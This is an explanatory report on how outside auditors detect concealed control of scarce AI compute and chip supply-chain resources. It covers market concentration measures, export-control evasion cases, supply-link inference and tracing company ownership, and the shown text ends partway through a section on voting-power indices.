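# Detecting concealed control of bottleneck resources in AI compute and chip supply chains

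## The scarce inputs, the kinds of control and the people who audit them

The most capable AI systems run on specialised processors that only a handful of companies can make. Governments restrict who may buy these processors, and companies compete to have their orders filled first. Regulators, rivals, lenders and researchers therefore want to know who actually decides where the processors go, which invoices and company registers often don't show. Detecting concealed control means working this out from outside the organisation concerned. The methods come from older fields such as corporate due diligence, customs enforcement and arms-control inspection, and the evidence ranges from loan documents and trade statistics to satellite images and the hardware itself.

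### From lithography machine to cloud tenant

Making an AI chip starts with lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds EUV machines. It sold 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML expects demand for its lithography systems to exceed its production capacity in 2027 and 2028, and some customers are already interested in ordering for 2030.

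Many of these machines go to foundries, companies that manufacture chips designed by others. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, relies on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC. Those shares cover all kinds of chips, including display drivers for televisions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, puts TSMC's share at about 90% for the most advanced manufacturing processes, which produce AI chips. TrendForce found no free capacity on TSMC's 3-, 4- and 5-nanometre lines.

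An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. Three companies dominate the HBM market. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* gives their rounded shares for the second quarter of 2026 as 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron. Samsung had 15% a year earlier, so these shares can change quickly.

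Advanced packaging joins processor and memory into one working chip. TSMC's version, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), places the two side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Conventional packaging cannot make the connections dense enough, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. TSMC runs essentially all CoWoS capacity. Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* reports that TSMC is aiming for 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. That is roughly double the 65,000 to 75,000 that Epoch AI, citing industry analysts, gives for the end of 2025. Capacity was still short in April 2026, and the shortage had spread to packaging materials and production equipment, according to TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026).

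Epoch AI estimates that the foundry makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. The unfinished product is therefore with suppliers for about four months, during which the eventual buyer may appear in their order books but not in any public record.

Server makers mount the finished chips in racks. One of Nvidia's NVL72 racks holds 72 of its graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of processor it sells for AI. Hewlett Packard Enterprise is among the largest server makers, and Inspur is the largest in China. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that chip vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler that doesn't intend to run the chips. The first buyer an investigator finds in the sales records can therefore be a middleman.

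The servers then go to data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which the industry calls hyperscalers, owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their data centres often run other companies' work. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company.

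Shares of computing capacity need a common unit, because one AI chip may do several times the work of another. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, after Nvidia's H100 processor. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate for 8-bit operations by the H100's rate, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. If a chip does not support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit rate. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the peak rate of an H100, so one million TPUv7s make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures only peak arithmetic, and Epoch AI warns that chips have different strengths and weaknesses. Two clusters with the same score can perform quite differently if one has less memory or slower links between its chips.

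### Bottlenecks, chokepoints and control

A *bottleneck resource* is a scarce input to AI computing that nobody can replace quickly. A *chokepoint* is a stage of the supply chain where one or a few parties can deny an input to everyone downstream. The two often coincide, but not always. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. Packaging and memory were therefore tighter bottlenecks than fabrication that year. Fabrication was still a chokepoint, because a designer that TSMC turned away would have had almost nowhere else to go.

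The chokepoint idea draws on the study of international relations. *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, connects it with what the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call "weaponized interdependence", in which a state with authority over the central nodes of a network uses them to cut off its adversaries. A large market share alone does not give a state that power. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* puts Japan's share of the market for wafer-handling machines at 88%, based on data from about 2021, but the machines are relatively simple and five other countries also make them.

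Who controls AI chips is worth knowing for as long as chips are scarce. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disputes that chips are a lasting chokepoint, because developers such as China's DeepSeek have learned to get more out of less hardware. That may well be right over a long enough period, but the argument is about whether withholding chips will hold back a rival's AI. The article also accepts that export controls do seem to limit the computing resources of Chinese companies.

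In this report, *control* means the practical power to decide who receives, holds or uses a resource. That power can come from ownership, a contract or loan, physical possession, or use. Control is *concealed* when it does not show in the name, registration or declared ownership of the apparent holder.

Ownership is the kind of control that registers record, but it can still be hard to determine. Outside investors or developers share ownership of some data centres of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and will share ownership of Meta's planned Hyperion site. Such arrangements often use a joint venture or a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold one asset. Epoch AI attributes ownership informally and may list the technology company as the owner of the whole site.

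A contract or a loan can give a party a great deal of control over resources it does not own. Lenders accept AI chips as collateral, which gives them a claim on the hardware if the borrower stops paying. Customers also reserve a supplier's output in advance. Creative Strategies, an analyst firm, estimates that Nvidia has secured about 650,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, roughly half of the year's production, on lines TSMC owns. The estimate rests on the firm's own supply-chain enquiries and deserves some caution, but reserving capacity in this way is ordinary practice.

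Whoever runs the building has physical possession of the machines and can unplug or remove them. The *end user*, the party whose work ultimately runs on the chips, has use of them.

In a hypothetical case, a leasing company in Dublin owns 4,000 AI chips. It bought them with a loan from a New York credit fund, and it needs the fund's consent to move the chips or change the tenant. The chips are in a data centre near Oslo, where a Norwegian operator controls physical access. A software company in Toronto rents the whole cluster to train its models. A search of the Irish company register finds only the leasing company, which has perhaps the least control of the four. While everyone pays on time, the Toronto company decides what runs. If the leasing company defaults, that decision passes to the fund, and the operator can cut the power in a dispute. If the Toronto company takes instructions from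 a backer it has never disclosed, control over the cluster's use is concealed, even though every contract may be genuine.

### Who conceals control, and why

Buyers who face US export controls have the most obvious motive to conceal control. The main instrument against particular buyers is the Entity List, on which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names companies, research institutions, government bodies and individuals (*Entity List FAQs*, 2016). An entry can also cover an address. To list a party, the BIS rule requires a reasonable belief that it takes part in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Each entry specifies which goods need a licence before anyone can export or re-export them to the listed party, or transfer them to it within a country. Officials typically review licence applications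 with a presumption of denial, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

A buyer's absence from the list is weak evidence in its favour, because a listed company can try to buy through an unlisted firm and the list can go a long time without new names. The United States imposed sanctions on Inspur in 2023 and later added six of its subsidiaries, some of which had helped it get round the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. After October 2025 the department added no names until 23 November 2026, when it listed Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation over whether it had diverted AI chips to China, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). (*Diversion* means passing a controlled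 good to a user or place that the authorisation did not cover.)

Because TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, much also depends on whether US rules cover goods made in foreign factories. Some Entity List entries carry a "Footnote 4", which extends the restrictions to foreign-made products that rely on American technology. The November 2026 entries lack it, and Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that they would have almost no effect on purchases of Nvidia's AI processors. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that BIS rejected this reading. BIS seems to be right, because a separate rule on advanced computing chips already applies worldwide.

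Other controls apply to particular countries. Since 19 November 2026, shipments of high-end AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil have required a licence, with an exemption for US-based companies and their subsidiaries. Whether a buyer needs a licence can now depend on its parent company, which gives some buyers a new reason to misstate who owns them.

Companies also hide control from competitors. A firm that wants an unusually large share of next year's memory or packaging has good reason to keep quiet, because rivals might rush to place their own orders and the supplier might raise its price. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so a rival cannot work out hidden orders by subtracting known orders from the total. Quiet buying of memory may have left a trace. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* reports that the share of HBM it could not assign to the four big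 chip designers rose to about 38% in the last quarter of 2024. The rise fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling before US export controls arrived, but the unassigned share also includes errors in the estimates.

For states, the motive is still mostly hypothetical. Researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit the development of the most powerful AI by controlling the hardware, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. In the scheme the paper describes, most existing chips come under monitoring because governments declare them when they join the agreement. A government that wanted to continue a forbidden programme would leave some chips undeclared, and it could place them with an obscure private company or on a military base.

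Concealed control is often legal. Special-purpose vehicles, loans against hardware, confidential supply contracts and rented servers are common, and the parties often have no duty to disclose them publicly. Stockpiling before a rule takes effect does not breach the rule. A party breaks the law when it ships without a required licence, lies to a regulator or omits an owner it must disclose. An investigator who finds a hidden lender or tenant has learned something about control but has not yet shown wrongdoing.

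### What different auditors can see

An *outside auditor* is anyone who examines control without belonging to the organisation being examined. The term covers regulators, inspectors, researchers, journalists and commissioned firms, who differ mainly in what they can access.

Researchers and journalists work mainly from public material such as company accounts, building permits, analysts' estimates and commercial satellite images. They can learn a fair amount from it about who owns chips, less about where the chips are, and least about who uses them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. The facilities that Epoch AI has identified house only 15% of the chips, partly because that project looked only for large sites. Epoch AI credits rented capacity to the cloud company that owns it, and Air Street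 Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) likewise counts GPUs by owner or operator and leaves tenants out. Epoch AI's ownership figures for China also leave out smuggled chips, which an export-control investigator would most like to find.

Regulators and courts can demand contracts, invoices, bank records and customer files, which a journalist sees only if someone leaks them. These documents can reveal a lender's veto or a capacity reservation that no register would show. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that Commerce officials requested Megaspeed's sales records in May 2025 as part of the US inquiry into the company. But these legal powers are weaker abroad, and documents contain only what somebody chose to write down, so a front company's books can be in perfect order and still hide who controls it. Commissioned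 firms, which a lender or supplier might hire to check a customer, depend on consent. They can read only what their contract allows, and the party that pays them usually sets the scope.

Inspectors with physical access can count the chips and compare serial numbers with sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how they could then determine how the chips are used, with tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of the work the operator says it did. But inspecting the hardware doesn't reveal lenders or shareholders, so an inspector in the data hall near Oslo would learn nothing there about the fund in New York.

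Inspectors also need to know which building to enter. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellite surveillance reliably detects facilities above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. If each of the 4,000 chips in the invented case matched a TPUv7, the cluster would total 9,200 H100-equivalents, slightly below that threshold.

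## Measuring which inputs are chokepoints

To find a chokepoint, an analyst lists the inputs to an AI chip, measures how concentrated the supply of each one is, and estimates how long customers would need to replace a supplier. The analyst then examines the suppliers' own suppliers and identifies who controls each company. Published research is much stronger on concentration than on replacement times or control. The weakness on control matters because attributing a company's market share to the wrong owner also makes the concentration figures wrong.

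### Listing the inputs

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer*, a free online map of advanced chip production that draws on CSET's research, is a convenient starting point. It divides production into stages and each stage into processes, then lists the machines and materials each process needs. Fabrication, for example, includes deposition (adding thin films to the wafer), photolithography and etching. It also gives suppliers' market shares by country and, since July 2025, often by company.

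The list of inputs has to be fine-grained. Using an earlier version of the data, Lin estimated that American firms held 90% of the market for rapid thermal processing tools and Japanese firms held 84% of the market for tube-based diffusion and deposition tools. Both types count as deposition equipment. A list that grouped all deposition tools together would make the two countries look like competitors, when each dominates a different type of machine.

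The Explorer gives an input its darkest colour if suppliers from one country hold more than 75% of the market, and a medium shade if three or fewer countries hold 75%. This rule suits a government worried about another government better than it suits a company, because three rival Japanese firms with 30% each would get the same colour as a single Japanese monopolist.

Most of the market shares date from 2024, and a few from 2019. The Explorer has no figures on the capacity or location of individual factories. It also covers only logic chips, so a list for AI computing needs separate entries for high-bandwidth memory, servers and cloud services.

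### Measuring concentration

The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all the suppliers' market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one supplier's share in per cent. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of many small firms scores close to zero. Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, which explains how the antitrust agencies judge mergers, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. If a merger adds more than 100 points in such a market, the agencies presume that it harms competition. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) point out in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* that the economist Albert Hirschman devised the index to measure the economic power of nations, not firms.

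Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for the layers of the AI supply chain. Dividing 10,000 by a score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce that score, which is easier to picture.

| Layer | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
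| Cloud platforms | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of frontier AI models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

Concentration rises steeply towards the physical inputs. The scores depend on which market share estimates are used. Counterpoint Research's figures for high-bandwidth memory in the second quarter of 2026 give 50² + 33² + 18² = 3,913, which is somewhat below Akimitsu's score but still more than twice the 1,800 threshold.

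These concentration scores depend even more on where the analyst draws the market's boundary. TSMC's 72.5% share of all foundry revenue contributes about 5,256 points, while its share of roughly 90% of the most advanced processes contributes about 8,100. Akimitsu also reports the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration alone is not a reliable sign of market power, since an efficient firm can win a large share in a competitive market. Akimitsu replies that each of these layers is a single production step that customers can't work around. This is convincing for EUV lithography, but it assumes that customers cannot switch, which the analyst still has to establish for each input.

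Concealed control falsifies the index directly. Suppose that three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, supply a chemical that chip factories need, with shares of 55%, 25% and 20%. The published index is

55² + 25² + 20² = 3,025 + 625 + 400 = 4,050.

Now suppose that one undisclosed owner controls both Birch and Cedar. Customers really face two independent suppliers, with 55% and 45%, and the index should be

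55² + 45² = 3,025 + 2,025 = 5,050.

The rise of 1,000 points is twice the product of the two hidden partners' shares (2 × 25 × 20), because (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by 2ab. If Birch and Cedar had merged openly, the increase would have been ten times the 100 points that US agencies regard as significant. A customer that buys from both companies as insurance against Alder has only one independent fallback supplier, though it believes it has two.

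An undisclosed tie between suppliers always makes the published index too low. The size of the error depends on their market shares. For a secret link between Alder and Cedar, it would be 2,200 points. The error can also put a market in the wrong concentration category. If two cloud companies with 15% and 14% of the market secretly had the same owner, correcting for this would raise Akimitsu's score for cloud platforms by 420 points to 1,830. An apparently competitive layer would then count as highly concentrated, but an analyst could not tell this from the published index alone.

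### Estimating how long a replacement takes

A concentrated market does little harm if customers can switch suppliers quickly. To replace a supplier, a chipmaker has to find another one, test its product and wait for it to expand production. Suppose a chipmaker loses its supplier of a speciality gas. It has three months' stock, needs six months to approve a new source, and then has to wait nine months for extra capacity. It would have no gas for twelve months. A rival buying in the same market, and so facing the same HHI, might lose no production if it has already approved a second source with gas to spare.

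Losing access to an input is usually more dangerous than paying more for it. Akimitsu notes that many upstream inputs are only a small part of the final product's cost. If a gas accounts for 1% of a chip's cost, doubling the gas's price raises the chip's cost by about 1%, but losing the gas stops production. Spending on an input is therefore a poor measure of how badly customers need it.

Estimates of replacement time are harder to find than market shares, and they often rest on expert judgement. In an older brief, CSET judged that China would very likely fail to build a competitive photolithography industry within a decade, citing the technology's complexity, a shortage of skilled workers and the established suppliers' advantages. The forecast has held up reasonably well so far. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors*,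 Chinese toolmakers gained notable market share between 2019 and 2024 in polishing, dry etching and deposition equipment, but lithography remained a critical constraint.

Minerals show why an analyst should ask exactly what a newcomer would have to build. One country produces almost all of the world's gallium, and Akimitsu gives gallium production a score of about 9,800. But gallium is a trace by-product of aluminium ores, which are common. A country that wants its own supply therefore needs refining capacity rather than a rare deposit, and the replacement time is how long it takes to build a plant.

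Economists often measure substitution with a trade elasticity, which describes how strongly buyers shift between suppliers when relative prices change. *International Power* (2025) uses this elasticity to measure one country's power over another. It compares how much each country depends on imports from the other, sector by sector, and gives more weight to sectors with a low elasticity, where switching is hard. For the same imbalance in dependence, a sector with an elasticity of 2 counts twice as much as one with an elasticity of 4. The method covers many sectors consistently. However, an elasticity describes how buyers respond to prices, and a customer that suddenly loses a supplier may have far less time to adjust.

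Recent changes in market share can also mislead. Samsung's quick gains in high-bandwidth memory are weak evidence of how long a company that has never made such memory would need to do the same.

### Measuring criticality in a network

An HHI score describes one input at a time, but a shortage spreads from one input to the next. Network analysis treats countries or companies as nodes and the trade between them as links. A node's *degree*, the simplest measure of its importance, is its number of links. *Betweenness* measures how often a node lies on the shortest route between two others. Neither measure accounts for substitutes. A trader that buys from 40 mines and sells to 40 refiners has a degree of 80, but its customers might easily bypass it. A small purifier that links one chemical maker to one chip factory has a degree of only two, but the factory may stop production if the purifier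 does.

In a removal test, the analyst deletes a node from a model of the network and works out what the others can no longer make. *Reconstructing supply networks* (Mungo, Brintrup and colleagues, 2023) describes the Economic Systemic Risk Index, which applies this test to companies. The calculation removes one firm, works out the effect on its suppliers and customers, and traces the losses through the network until it stabilises. The firm's score is the percentage by which the economy's total output falls. A small company can score highly if the model includes the link that makes it essential.

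*Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* (2025), from the University of Virginia's National Security Data and Policy Institute (NSDPI), has four parts. The July study examines lock-in and substitutability in the materials that go into microelectronics. It combines network analysis, machine learning and qualitative judgement to find exporters that have an outsized effect on the global flow of value in these materials and also have unusual export patterns. Unusual patterns are a proxy for being hard to replace, because if a country's exports resemble those of several others, one of them can probably step in. For the highest-ranked countries, NSDPI then looked for potential substitutes and assessed how unusual each country's position really was.

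The method identified the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Turkey, the United States and Japan as both dominant in particular materials and unusually placed. The researchers acknowledged that it gave China too little weight and called for more validation. This is a serious weakness, since China's dominance of several materials is well known. A method that underweights a known chokepoint may also miss unknown ones, so the ranking is best read as a list of candidates for closer study.

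In April 2025 NSDPI compared United Nations trade records with geological data for 18 materials and found signs that key materials pass through several export points, so the country on a customs form may be a transit point. Many of the materials are by-products of metals such as lead and zinc, so chip production depends on markets that have little to do with chips. In its May study, NSDPI simulated the loss of well-connected countries and found that removing the top 10% was enough to fragment the whole network for many key materials.

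For the June study, NSDPI used trade data from 2017 to 2024 to rank countries by the shock their removal would cause. The United States was especially exposed to exporters of processed inputs, including China, Britain and Germany. China depended heavily on Brazil, Myanmar and Thailand. The United States also relied on Brazil, which is rarely mentioned in discussions of chip controls.

Trade data record the results of past investment, so they would miss a refinery that opens next year. They also cannot show whether a buyer has no alternative supplier or has never looked for one. The July study acknowledges both problems. Country totals also do not show which company within a country is dominant, or who controls it.

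### Inferring suppliers one tier further up

Manufacturers usually know their direct suppliers but know less about each tier beyond them. Suppliers have a commercial reason to conceal where they buy, because their customers might start buying there directly. A manufacturer may therefore not realize that two apparently separate suppliers depend on the same factory further up the chain. No public dataset fills this gap, and Mungo and colleagues estimate that the main existing datasets together include less than 1% of the world's 300 million firms.

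Brintrup, Wichmann and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Hidden Links in Supply Networks*, tried to infer the missing links from the known ones. They used an industry database to map the networks behind three carmakers, Jaguar Land Rover, Saab and Volvo. For every pair of companies they calculated four features:

- how often the two companies' types of product go together as input and output elsewhere in the network, as fabric and car seats do
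- how often customers of one company also buy from the other
- how far the two product ranges overlap, which may mark the companies as competitors
- how many known links the companies already have

The researchers trained two standard classifiers on 70% of the links and on pairs of companies with no known link. They then tested whether the classifiers could recover the other 30% of the links.

The area under the curve (AUC) was between 0.79 and 0.81 for all three networks. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen real link higher than a randomly chosen unlinked pair. Guessing would give 0.5, so this was a decent result, but it is easy to overrate because known links are rare. The Jaguar Land Rover network had 2,491 of them among more than a million possible links. One classifier recovered 501 of the 749 links in its test but also flagged 45,878 pairs with no known link,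 so only about one flagged pair in 93 was a confirmed link. Some of the others may have been real links missing from the database, but there were too many to investigate them all.

With a stricter threshold, one classifier found about 300 correct links for Volvo at 50% precision, but it missed 81% of the links in the test. This is often acceptable for an investigator, because about 600 leads, half of them correct, are more useful than 135,000 that are almost all wrong.

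Later models have higher scores. A follow-up from the same research group, *A machine learning approach for predicting hidden links in supply chain*, used a graph neural network, which learns patterns from the network around each pair instead of relying on features chosen by a researcher. Mungo and colleagues report an AUC of about 0.95 for it, though its predictions are hard to interpret. They also report 0.91 to 0.95 for a model that uses only firms' sales, industry and location. That model's AUC was still above 0.75 when it predicted links in a country outside its training data. It did much worse when researchers trained it on a commercial database of large firms and tested it on Ecuador's tax records, or the reverse. An AUC from one dataset may therefore not carry over to another, and a model trained on carmakers may not suit chipmaking.

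Having people check the predictions is a more practical test. For *Discovering Supply Chain Links with Augmented Intelligence* (2021), nine experts looked for public evidence of 180 links that a model had ranked among its top twenty for a company. They confirmed nearly 39% of the links with American suppliers. The unconfirmed links were not necessarily wrong, because a real link may leave no public evidence.

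Other researchers extract the links from text. Köse, Diem and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models*, started with 21,000 semiconductor-related firms and had a language model search their archived web pages for suppliers, partners and owners. In a test against human readers, 88% of the pages the model flagged described a business relationship, and the model found 70% of the pages that did. The resulting network contains more than 1,300 firms. *Helicase* (2026) uses software agents that search for new sources when a map has gaps, so it can combine facts that appear in separate sources.

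Köse and colleagues compared the supply links they found on web pages with those in the commercial database S&P Capital IQ. For the firms that both covered, the web pages gave 1,692 links and the database gave 3,031, but only 380 appeared in both. Ecologists estimate animal populations from the overlap between two rounds of trapping. The same calculation suggests a total of 1,692 × 3,031 / 380, or about 13,500 links, of which the two sources together found roughly a third. This estimate is very rough because it assumes that the sources are independent and that the links are genuine and comparable. Still, it suggests that two good sources can miss a large part of a network.

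Neither approach is designed to catch deliberate concealment. A predictive model learns from recorded links between companies and looks for similar pairs. A front company that buys an ordinary product from an ordinary supplier may therefore get a high score, while an arrangement with no precedent gets a low one. Web pages show only what companies want to advertise. Investigators can use an inferred link to decide which invoices to request, but they should not treat it as a finding until a document or a witness confirms it.

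### From market share to the power to deny

In Farrell and Newman's account of weaponized interdependence, a state can cut an adversary off from a network, which they call the *chokepoint effect*. A state with jurisdiction over the network's hubs can also watch what passes through them, the *panopticon effect*, as *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) explains. Clayton and colleagues give examples of both from finance: the United States cut Russian banks off from the SWIFT payment-messaging system, and it pressured the bank HSBC to disclose transactions linked to Huawei. The panopticon effect is useful to auditors because a company that can refuse to supply an input usually also has records of who ordered it.

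Clayton and colleagues model coercion as a country threatening to withhold an input unless its target makes a concession. The target gives in if losing the input would harm it more than making the concession. The threat is stronger when the country controls several inputs and can withhold them together. Most threats turn out to be weak, either because the country doesn't control enough of the input or because the target can find a good substitute.

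Their most useful result for measuring chokepoints is that power rises disproportionately as control of an input becomes complete. With 95% of the supply, a country leaves its target almost no alternative. With 85% it has much less leverage. A textbook formula illustrates why. If suppliers with a combined share s of spending disappear, the effective cost of the input is multiplied by

(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1)),

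where σ, which must be above 1, measures how easily buyers can substitute one supplier's product for another's. With σ = 2 this is simply 1/(1 − s). Losing 85% of the supply multiplies the cost by 6.7, and losing 95% multiplies it by 20. The numbers are illustrative and are not Clayton and colleagues' estimates, but they fit the argument. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, the same economists conclude that countries could gain much of the security they want by diversifying a few key inputs.

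The argument assumes that the remaining supplier can serve a customer that loses its main source, which may not hold for AI hardware. TSMC's most advanced lines have no free capacity, and a smaller supplier with 10% of the market can't help if other customers have already reserved its output. In a shortage, the relevant measure is each supplier's share of uncommitted supply, which is rarely public.

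A large market share can also overstate a seller's power to deny access. American firms have 96% of the market for chip design software, according to Lin, but software is easier to transfer than a lithography machine, so a seller may struggle to keep it from a determined user. A threat that works leaves little trace in trade data, because the target complies and the goods keep flowing. Clayton and colleagues tried to detect such threats by having language models read company earnings calls and analysts' reports, where executives discuss threats that nobody has yet carried out. They found that Western firms largely reported complying with US demands to sell less of certain technologies to China. This method can capture only what executives are willing to discuss in front of investors.

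The last step is to identify who controls each supplier, which can change the result even when no one is concealing ownership. Lin listed 43% of the market for core chip designs under Britain because the supplier, ARM, is based there, although its owner is Japanese. The Explorer's current rule assigns a company to the country where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, which would move that share to Japan. To apply the rule, the analyst must know the ultimate parent, and this may require tracing ownership through several layers of companies.

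Small suppliers deserve particular attention. Suppose one company has 85% of the market for an input, and two apparently independent rivals have 10% and 5%. The HHI is 7,350. If the market leader secretly controls the larger rival, the true HHI is 9,050, or 23% higher. But by the formula above, the cost to a customer that loses the leader and everything it controls triples, from 6.7 to 20 times the original. An investigator with time to trace only one owner would do better to trace the 10% rival's than the market leader's.

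## Tracing ownership through layers of companies

To find out who ultimately owns a supplier or a buyer, an auditor draws an *ownership graph*. Its nodes are companies and people, and each arrow runs from an owner to a company and is labelled with the size of the stake. The auditor starts with the company on the invoice, looks up its shareholders, then looks up theirs, and stops at a person, a government or a publicly traded company that no single shareholder dominates. The auditor then uses the graph to judge who has control, but the usual methods can give completely different answers for the same chain of companies.

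### Building the ownership graph

Company registers typically record a company's number, address and directors, and some also record its shareholders. Publicly traded companies have to disclose more, including their large shareholders and main subsidiaries, so it is often easier to start with a listed parent company and trace its subsidiaries. For example, a private company in California may publish nothing about its owner, even though the owner's annual report in Hong Kong names it as a subsidiary. Lawsuits can also reveal ownership. Court filings describe Aivres, a Californian maker of AI servers, as an indirect subsidiary of the Chinese company IEIT Systems, according to IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners*. Because ownership can change, each recorded ownership link needs a date as well as a source.

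Former names matter because trade records and blacklists are usually searchable by name. Aivres did business as Inspur Systems until the United States put its Chinese parent group, Inspur, on the Entity List in March 2023. The New York Times' *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips* reports that the sign outside its office changed soon afterwards. A search for "Inspur" would miss its later shipments. But a company normally keeps its registration number when it changes its name, so an auditor can use the number to find all its names and search for each one.

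A shared director can connect companies that have no shareholder in common. Li Qiang chairs Yuxing InfoTech Investment Holdings, the Shenzhen company that owns the Californian data-centre firm RiCloud AI. He also became chairman of Agencia Comercial Spirits, a whisky importer that plans to lease servers from RiCloud AI, according to CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*. But Li Qiang is a common name, shared by the politician who became China's premier in 2023. An auditor therefore needs a second detail, such as a date of birth or a career history in a stock-exchange filing, before linking the companies.

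Shared addresses are weaker evidence, since formation agents register hundreds of unrelated companies at a single office. Visiting the address is often more useful. New Matrix, a Chinese firm that the US Commerce Department cleared in 2026 to assemble Nvidia's H200 chips into servers, gave an address in a Beijing industrial park. *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (The New York Times, 2026) reported that the site was an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling, and that the property managers had no record of the company. Chinese corporate records connected its owners to a private equity fund that the United States had blacklisted in 2024. Two analysts who examined the records believed that New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with the fund. The empty office alone would not have supported that suspicion, because many young companies register one address and work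 at another.

Matching records from different countries is harder because no single identifier covers all companies. The Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that firms need for many financial trades, is reliable where it exists, but small private companies rarely have one. Without it, the auditor first strips endings such as "Inc." and "Co., Ltd." from the names and puts them in one alphabet and spelling system. Software then finds pairs with similar names, and the auditor accepts a pair only if an independent detail also matches, such as a registration number, a director or an address. For a Chinese company, it is best to find the name in Chinese characters first, because its English name may be only a trade name and different Chinese names can look identical in Latin letters.

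A successful match may still prove fairly little. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) compared Nvidia's directory of more than 120 partners in China with Chinese government procurement records. At least 23 had won contracts since 2022, worth about $250,000 on average, to supply bodies that are on the Entity List or have military ties. Some tenders specified Nvidia chips, but the records did not show that every deal included them, and an award does not prove delivery. Nvidia replied that any company can join its partner network and that members do not necessarily receive its products. An investigator can use the match to decide which companies to ask for invoices.

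### One chain, three answers

Suppose a company on the Entity List (a *listed* company, in export control terms) owns 60% of company A. A owns 50% of B, and B owns 50% of C. An auditor wants to know whether the listed company controls C.

A cascading 50 per cent rule tests ownership one link at a time. If a listed company owns at least half of company A, A counts as its property. If A owns at least half of company B, B also counts as the listed company's property, and the same applies to company C if B owns at least half of it.

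Multiplying the stakes gives a very different result:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.15, or 15%.

This is the listed company's share of C's profits. If C pays out $1 million and each company passes on what it receives, $150,000 reaches the listed company. Where several chains lead to C, the auditor multiplies the ownership stakes along each chain and adds the results. If C also owns 20% of B, the two companies form a loop, and 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of every dollar B pays out comes back to B and is paid out again. Dividing by 1 − 0.10 accounts for this and raises the listed company's share of C to 0.15 / 0.90, or about 16.7%.

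The third method measures voting power with the Shapley-Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik devised in 1954 for committees. If shareholders join a coalition one at a time, the shareholder whose votes first give it more than half of the total is *pivotal*. A shareholder's index is the proportion of all possible joining orders in which that shareholder is pivotal.

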